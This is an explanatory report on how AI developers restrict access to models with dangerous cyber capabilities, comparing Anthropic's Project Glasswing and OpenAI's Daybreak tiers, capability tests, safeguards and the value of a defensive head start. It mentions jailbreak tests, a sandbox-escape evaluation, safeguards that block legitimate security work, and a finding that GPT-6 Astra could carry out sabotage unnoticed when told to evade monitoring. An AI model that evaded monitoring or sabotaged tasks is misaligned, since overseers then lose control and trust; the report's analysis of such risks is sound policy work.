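# Restricting access to AI models with dangerous capabilities, and what it means for multilateral governance

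## What restricted access to an AI model is

Restricted access is the practice of offering an AI model, or one of its capabilities, only to users whom the developer has approved. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began a programme to restrict access to models that can find and exploit software flaws. Such a model could help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and the company makes the initial decision about who gets it. These decisions matter far outside the United States, where both companies are based, because the same operating systems and browsers are used worldwide. They therefore also concern international bodies, which are institutions that several states set up together, such as a United Nations panel or an agency of the European Union.

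### Hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let users send requests over the internet, either through an app or, from other software, through an API (application programming interface). This is called a hosted model. If the developer instead publishes the file for download, the model is open-weight. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares hosting to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because users can work with the tool without getting the information they would need to rebuild it.

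A developer that hosts its model can monitor requests, cap their number, close an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a published model down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private machines and a motivated person will find one. Users can also remove a downloaded model's protections by training it further on examples they choose ("fine-tuning"). A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot reverse publication.

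Hosting a model still does not fully prevent unauthorised access. Approved users can share passwords or screens, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker first offered a hosted version. Weights can also be stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

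### The range of release choices

Solaiman sorted model releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and separated two decisions that people often treat as one. The technical decision is whether users reach the model through an app, an API or a download. The other is whether access is public or gated, meaning that someone selects the users. A developer can gate a download as well as an API, but recipients of a file can pass it on, so gating works much better on hosted models.

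Options for access to a dangerous capability can usefully be ordered by how much control the developer keeps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind one of the two programmes, has already moved from internal use to use by vetted partners.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Only the team that builds and studies it | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher, which the company announced but kept closed |
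| Internal use | The developer's staff | Everything | Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 |
| Vetted partners | Organisations or people the developer approves | Membership, rules and limits | Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026 |
| Public release with safeguards | Anyone, but the system refuses or blocks dangerous requests | Safeguards, rules and accounts | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Full public release | Anyone, with no safeguard aimed at the capability | Rules and accounts; safeguards can follow later | OpenAI's hosted models before 2025, as far as hacking is concerned |
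| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing in the copies already taken | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |

The date in the row on full public release comes from OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which dates the company's first safeguards specific to cyber misuse to 2025. Some developers publish the training data and code as well as downloadable weights, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its model GPT-J.

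A company can make several of these choices at once. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 to the public with safeguards and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less, only to vetted users, so everyone else loses some security functions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview entirely from anyone outside its access scheme, who therefore could not use it even for ordinary programming and reasoning.

### The basic terms

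A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused it, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and writing the code to exploit it. Such capabilities are usually dual use, meaning they can help both defenders and attackers, so the task alone does not show the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in either repairing the code or attacking it.

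Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or make the system around it block them. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse to steal login credentials and added automated monitors for suspicious activity. Because attackers and defenders can make the same requests, a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also stop some honest security staff. OpenAI concedes that its restrictions have caused such friction. Vetting is one way to reduce this problem, because the developer can check who is making a request when the request itself does not reveal its purpose.

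A vetted partner programme is a scheme in which a developer checks applicants and gives those it approves access to a restricted model. Many programmes have access tiers, which set what an approved user may do and which checks apply. Under OpenAI's current rules, for example, the Daybreak Blue tier covers checking software fixes, while test attacks on a client's network require the Daybreak Red tier and stronger verification. The aim of a programme is to give defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability and attackers have no equivalent. A bank has used its head start if it fixes a flaw in May and criminals get a comparable model in August.

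Disputes over who should run such programmes are about authority, which can mean three things. Formal authority is the legal right to decide. The home government, the one with legal power over the developer, has it when a statute lets officials forbid a sale abroad. Epistemic authority belongs to those on whom others rely for knowledge. The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to gain it. Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text, which is meant to give governments a common base of evidence but makes no policy recommendations and is not binding. Someone has practical authority when others in fact obey them. A developer that turns down an applicant has it because the applicant has no other way to use that hosted model, regardless of the law. A supplier club is a group of developers or states that jointly hold a technology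 and agree among themselves who may receive it. Such a club can have a great deal of practical authority with very little formal authority.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others should respect. People also use the word to mean that others do accept a decision, and either can exist without the other. A bank refused a place in a programme may accept the refusal because it has no alternative, but that doesn't show that the company had the right to refuse it.

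### From GPT-2 to structured access

The first well-known case was GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters that is weak by today's standards. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company withheld the model's weights, dataset and training code, and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automated production of spam and abuse. The company hoped to gain time for a discussion. It described the decision as an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work.

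In May 2019 OpenAI adopted staged release and partnership-based sharing. Staged release meant publishing a family of models one at a time, from small to large, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out. Partnership-based sharing meant giving selected partners in AI and security early access to the two largest versions. The staged release took nine months. In a follow-up six months after the announcement, OpenAI predicted that the combination would probably become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the partners instead of the developer.

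Shevlane thought that releasing a smaller version of GPT-2 was the wrong kind of restriction, because a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks too, and anyone who downloads it can modify it. Shevlane called this approach selective disclosure and argued that it suits facts better than tools. Someone can reveal one medical record and conceal another, but practical know-how does not divide into a safe half and a harmful half. Users who know enough to apply it at all can apply it however they like. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the model without restriction.

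Structured access, Shevlane's alternative, lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the system, for what and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building a copy, for instance by training a new model on its outputs. In an early example, GPT-3, OpenAI approved users, sorted applications into allowed, forbidden and case-by-case, and could cut off users who broke the rules. Shevlane also pointed to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order first.

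One objection to restricted access is that it concentrates power in companies with something to sell. Shevlane replied that open release does not spread power in the way people assume, because it lets each user run the technology as they please but gives nobody a say over how others run it. Users would share in that decision only if access were part of a wider framework in which governments or independent civil society bodies set the standards. That seems right, but it is a case for building such a framework, and it does little to answer the objection for the years in which a developer decides alone.

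Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split access into the aspect of the model on offer (its weights, code or outputs), the style of access (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying) and the group that receives it, from the developer's own staff through governments and auditors to the general public. Governing access means deciding which groups get which styles of access to which aspects, and in what circumstances. They warned that lax decisions could spread unsecured models that nobody can retract, while overly tight ones could centralise power and delay safety research. They also criticised earlier work for focusing on public access and neglecting other groups, and said there was little hard evidence on the effects of different styles of access.

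They advised companies to publish their criteria for widening access, reversing that expansion or refusing to release a model. They envisaged the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) building consensus among states more slowly, in steps of 12, 24 and more than 36 months. The programmes of early 2026 began before that timetable ended.

### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

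OpenAI moved first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. OpenAI called the scheme an "identity and trust-based framework". Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. The company set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work. In April it said it was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added GPT-5.4-Cyber for those in the highest tiers.

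OpenAI has since renamed Trusted Access for Cyber as Daybreak Access. It introduced Daybreak as a broader security offering, and CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* lists Trusted Access for Cyber as one of its three tiers at launch. By 10 August, OpenAI was using the new name in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Strictly, Daybreak is the product family and Daybreak Access is the access scheme, but people use "Daybreak" for both.

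Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 organisations: Anthropic; Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. According to the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, partners could use it only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block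 their most dangerous outputs. In October 2026 it announced that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of the larger Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join.

The two companies started from different principles. Anthropic chose partners by the importance of what they protect, and argued that their systems make up a very large part of the world's shared exposure to attack. OpenAI wanted to admit users on the basis of verified identity and objective criteria. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* drew the same contrast and quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Both programmes still leave the final choice with the developer, because OpenAI writes the criteria, reviews the applications and tells applicants that approval is not automatic.

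### Access for use and access for testing

Access for use lets an organisation apply the model to its own work, for example by scanning its software for flaws. Access for testing lets an outside evaluator measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. Press reports and company announcements often mention the two kinds of access together, which makes them easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (16 April 2026) lists companies that had joined Trusted Access for Cyber, including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare. It also says that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had received GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI was not offering the model to US government agencies. Both can be true, because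 giving a government institute a model to test does not give ministries a tool for repairing their own networks.

Anthropic likewise gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which also cautions that the simulated networks lacked active defenders and gives security advice for organisations in general. Such testing produces knowledge that people outside the programme can use, but it leaves testers dependent on the company for access. The 2021 proposal for a release board was partly a response to the fear that auditors might lose early access if they shared unflattering results.

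A state gains different things from testing a model than from using it. A country whose institute tests a model becomes an authority on what the model can do, and other governments will turn to it for that knowledge, but its hospitals and banks may still have no access. A country whose banks are partners can use the model through them but may lack that authority. In a middle position, consultancies with Daybreak access work on a client's systems, but the client never uses the model itself. A company that says it has "shared" a model with a government could mean any of these arrangements.

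Programmes like these raise three questions. When is a restriction justified? How does selective access affect the authority of international bodies? What would make selective access legitimate, in the sense that others should respect the right to grant it?

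## Deciding whether there are grounds to restrict a model

Restricting a model keeps a useful tool from many people who would use it well, so a developer needs to show both that the model is dangerous and that the restriction would achieve something a public release with safeguards would not. A sound case for a vetted partner programme passes five tests. A model that fails one of them may still need some control, but probably a different one.

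| Test | Evidence needed | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the capability real? | Results on tasks the model cannot have memorised, with checks by people outside the company | Release the model normally |
| Does it add to what attackers can already do? | A comparison with the tools attackers have now, including older and downloadable models | Release it, since a restriction would mainly slow defenders |
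| Are safeguards still unable to separate good use from bad? | The share of attacks that filters miss, and the share of honest work they block | Release it with the filters on |
| Can vetted users do something protective with the time? | The speed at which they fix flaws, and an estimate of when attackers will catch up | Block the capability for nearly everyone, partners included |
| Would every milder measure fall short? | Trials of narrower limits, such as blocking one capability or checking identities | Use the milder measure |

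Benchmark scores can show that a capability is real and new, but they don't measure how fast hospitals install updates. Developers publish much less on that sort of question.

### What Mythos Preview can do

An attack on software has two stages. Someone finds a flaw, then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. A flaw that the software's makers don't know about is called a zero-day.

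Anthropic's fullest account of its testing is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw, and let it read, run and debug the code. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

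By 7 April 2026 this method had produced thousands of reports of high or critical severity, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. The total is partly projected from that sample, which was not random because Anthropic sends reviewers the most severe reports.

The oldest find was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The code that tracks which parts of a data transfer have arrived checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion away from the real one. This overflowed the arithmetic and made the system treat one number as both below one limit and above another. The system then tried to write to an empty address and crashed. The search took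 a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Zero-days are good evidence that a capability is real, because the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. In April, however, outsiders could check very few of them, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% and Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had those reports in April, but not that they are correct.

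The CyberGym benchmark is weaker evidence. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model is given a description of a known flaw and must reproduce it. Anthropic reported a score of 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, treats CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

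The two models differed much more in their ability to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines damage to one part of the browser, so the exploits were not complete attacks on a user's machine. Nearly all the successes in Anthropic's formal version of the test used the same two bugs, though Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed them.

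The AI Security Institute (AISI) independently confirmed Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit.

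In AISI's April test, the model failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Glasswing partners had received, so AISI's first figures understated the capabilities of the version partners were using.

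Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. Anthropic's system card also reports that, in other outside testing, an early version failed to find a new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox. In April, nobody had yet shown that the model would defeat a well-defended organisation.

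### What the model adds for attackers

Whether there are grounds to restrict a model depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as an outcome that people could not achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. That baseline makes sense for choosing which risks to study, but using it to decide whether to restrict a particular model overstates what the model adds, because an attacker in 2026 can already use other AI models. The better comparison is with the best tool that lacks effective safeguards and that an attacker can already get.

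Epoch AI reached different conclusions about the two stages of an attack. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into one index, and placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the same trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

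Two harder benchmarks show the difference. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process, a very serious breach, for 21 of the flaws. The only other model on the leaderboard to gain full control did so for 2, with help from proprietary software built around it. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview built 157 working exploits in the intended way with two hours per task, and Opus 4.6 built 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but the makers of ExploitBench verified the results and transcripts.

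The gain in finding flaws is less clear. No unsaturated public benchmark measures it, and the number of recorded flaws jumped after Glasswing launched, but so did spending on searching for them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage at this stage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

The evidence therefore supports restricting exploit-building much more strongly than restricting bug-finding. Cheng and colleagues call the model's ability to build exploits one of Anthropic's primary motives for the limited release. This ability also lowers the skill an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

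### Safeguards and milder measures

Anthropic could already sort requests when it restricted Mythos Preview. According to the system card, Anthropic's monitors covered three categories: prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic did not block any of these for vetted partners. It planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones in a public release.

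Those blocks had to withstand determined attackers without stopping too much legitimate work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. This was plausible, but readers had to take it on trust because Anthropic gave no figures for attacks missed or legitimate requests blocked.

Three months later, OpenAI tried a milder measure, releasing GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September and requiring special access only for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get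 past separate filters and monitors.

OpenAI acknowledged that it expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed when instructed to evade monitoring. The test results are OpenAI's own, but they suggest that by September a developer could offer a very capable model for ordinary work while holding back one dangerous use. They don't show that Anthropic could have done so in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview even for everyday programming. That total restriction was reasonable as a first step, but it became harder to defend as safeguards improved.

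### What a head start is worth

A partner programme for cyber capabilities makes sense only if defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them. Suppose defenders fix a share p of the known flaws each month. After one month a share 1 − p remains, after two months (1 − p)², and after L months (1 − p)^L. If attackers get an equivalent model after L months, the share already fixed by then is:

1 − (1 − p)^L

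| Share fixed each month (p) | Attackers catch up after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

In late May and early June, Anthropic expected models of this class to become widespread within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months is a rough check on that forecast, although it measures distance from a trend, not when criminals will get a model. Progress may also speed up. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months.

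When repair is slow, speeding it up matters more than lengthening the head start. If maintainers fix 2% of the remaining flaws each month and have a six-month lead, doubling the lead increases the share fixed by the time it ends by about 10 percentage points, while raising the monthly rate to 10% increases it by about 35. When maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws they already know about, a developer's money is better spent on speeding up repair than on finding more flaws. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching flaws.

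The formula relies on several assumptions, and most of them flatter the programme:

- Defenders know every flaw on the first day. If they instead find equal numbers at the start of each of six months, a 10% monthly rate fixes only 30% by the end.
- The rate stays constant. In practice maintainers may fix easy flaws first and leave old equipment until last.
- Every flaw matters equally, although one in a widely used browser can outweigh hundreds elsewhere.
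- Attackers have nothing until month L. A leak, a theft or a dishonest partner would shorten the lead.
- "Fixed" means that users have installed the repair.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. Attackers can see from a published patch where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public flaw identifier and the corresponding code change into a working exploit without human help. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Under its disclosure rules, Anthropic waits up to 135 days before publishing details of a flaw. If a maintainer took all 135 days to release a fix, users would have less than seven weeks of a six-month head start left to install it.

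The formula also leaves out the alternative of a public release, which would reduce L to zero but might raise p by bringing in many more defenders. Restriction is worthwhile only if the extra time protects more than the excluded defenders would have. Software flaws can at least be repaired, so Mythos Preview could pass the test of protective use. Anthropic had not yet passed it at launch, when fewer than 1% of the flaws had been patched.

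### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels in advance for risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

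A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Vetting users can count as a safeguard if the company can argue that the people it approves will not cause the harm in question. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

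By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that month that success on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical-level cyber capabilities in Astra. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in some training and said that it needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework.

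The final assessment combined benchmarks with expert testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a version of the test with 20 recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). Experts also saw it break out of a hardened browser and, separately, gain full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had to investigate, delay and explain itself because of the threshold, but it still assessed its own model and safeguards.

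Under the framework's marginal risk clause, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise overall risk. The clause accounts for the fact that a restriction is less useful once attackers can use another model, but it also means that the most careless competitor can lower the standard for everyone.

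Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos Preview at its own discretion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for risks from autonomous AI. Anthropic assessed the model against them and found the catastrophic risks low. It stated in the system card that the policy did not require the restriction. This discretion let Anthropic respond to a danger that its thresholds had not captured. But it had no published rule for when it would restrict a model because of its cyber abilities, or for when it would lift the restriction.

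Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose rules for users as well as developers. Their scheme has three tiers. AI for Learning covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously. AI for Exploration serves research and business, with identity checks and usage records that become stricter as capability rises. Full-Scale Frontier AI is open only to vetted organisations, with full records and no downloadable weights. Independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign systems to tiers.

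An assessor would rate each system on capability, on autonomy, on the consequences of failure in its field, and on its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier, so a company could not place an expert hacking system in the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid. The Capability Boundary, which is above all the tiers, is a level of capability and autonomy beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system. Permitted access shrinks to zero as a system approaches this boundary.

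For Mythos Preview, the scheme gives the same result as Anthropic's decision. Its result for Astra would differ from OpenAI's decision. Astra belongs in the frontier tier however good its filters are, because demonstrated safety widens access only within a tier. That makes the rule hard to game, but it leaves no room to ask whether a milder measure would do. The scheme also sorts whole systems, whereas OpenAI held back one capability and released the rest. At the upper limit, OpenAI's Critical level stops work until safeguards exist, while the Capability Boundary has no such exception. Toh and Jain describe their curves as illustrative and give no measured value for the boundary, so nobody could yet use it to decide on a particular model.

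### Biology, where no patch exists

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can help better-resourced teams create new weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The system card for Mythos Preview says it is hard to be confident about whether the model reaches CB-1, but Anthropic applied the matching safeguards and judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

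Evidence of this kind is harder to obtain than evidence about software. A researcher can run an exploit to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly build a pathogen to test a model's advice. Anthropic relied on expert judgement, automated tests and a trial in which biology PhD graduates used the model to draw up scenarios that specialists assessed. Anthropic again judged that the later Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than before. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

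The larger difference is that defenders against biological threats can do less with the time. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every customer, but vaccines and detection systems take far longer to develop and distribute. In the head-start formula, p is close to zero, so a lead of 6 or 12 months protects almost nobody. Limited access may still help trusted scientists work on defences, but it has to be justified by preventing misuse for as long as the danger lasts.

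Filters are also a more promising alternative in biology, because relatively few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic let Glasswing partners make cyber requests without automatic blocks, but for the same model it kept real-time filters on chemical and biological requests and made exceptions only through separate access controls. OpenAI likewise released ChatGPT Agent to the public in July 2025, although it rated the system High for biological risk. In biology, the grounds for restriction therefore support long-lasting filters with a few vetted exceptions rather than a temporary partner programme.

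### Objections to the case for restriction

Many sceptics suspected that the restriction was marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors that it is ahead, and by June Anthropic was offering a separate product, Claude Security, that scans code with its public models. *Claude Mythos*, by the commentator thezvi, responds that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 out of general caution about unknown effects, while Anthropic already had exploits. AISI's tests and the newer benchmarks are a better answer because they show that the danger was real without relying on Anthropic's description of its own model. Anthropic may also have enjoyed the publicity, which no capability test can rule out.

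Another possible motive is a shortage of computing power. Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's free credits run out, so one of AISI's attempts on a simulated network would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 if it used the full 100 million tokens. A company might well prefer not to offer such a model to everyone. But a shortage would explain a waiting list or a higher price better than it explains a rule that partners may use the model only for defence. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits is weak evidence against a shortage, because about 50 organisations are much easier to supply than the public. Anthropic's capacity figures for April would help to settle this. So would knowing whether the restriction ends when safeguards improve or when new data centres open.

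The objection that cheaper models find the same bugs is stronger. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a publicised flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so AISLE's claim does not show that the models are equal. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier AI tools, although several of these had already scanned curl and left little to find. Both cases still weaken any argument for restriction that depends on bug-finding, but they do not affect the evidence on exploits, where the models differ most.

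The most serious objection is that restriction harms the defenders it leaves out. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its programme then had about 50 initial partners and was adding roughly 150, which together made up a fraction of one percent of those who would need access. Some countries had no partner. OpenAI built its cybersecurity plan around "democratizing access" to defensive tools.

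Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software that others depend on, so one repair can protect millions of people who never use the model. It adds that defenders without access can still do a great deal with public models. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and advise organisations to start with public models and to install updates faster.

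These replies work for a company that runs standard software and updates it promptly. They offer much less to a hospital with custom-built systems that no partner will scan. They also offer much less to a utility that needs months to install a patch, because attackers can study the patch while the utility is still exposed. Such organisations bear much of the burden of a restriction and get little of the head start, so a developer that relies on the head-start argument should be able to explain what it is doing for them.

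## Vetting users and setting access tiers

A developer that restricts a model must decide who can use it and what each user may do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules, and Google has started to do something similar. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) notes that Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as revised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an organisation, adds exploit development and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers penetration testing of the systems that run power grids, aircraft or transfers between banks. OpenAI's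 Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing and research. OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval in addition to Red access.

A higher tier mostly gives users weaker safeguards. All three CVP tiers include the same Claude models, and Anthropic adjusts what it blocks in each tier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, is a specially trained version of the public GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

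### Checking the user, the request or the output

A filter on requests treats every user alike. Users don't need to provide a passport or company registration, and the filter can stop an attacker who has stolen an approved user's password. But it handles dual-use requests poorly, because a request rarely shows whether the user has permission to access the target system. Anthropic errs on the side of caution with its public models. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), these models' safeguards block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to reduce false positives. Other developers have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across frontier models.

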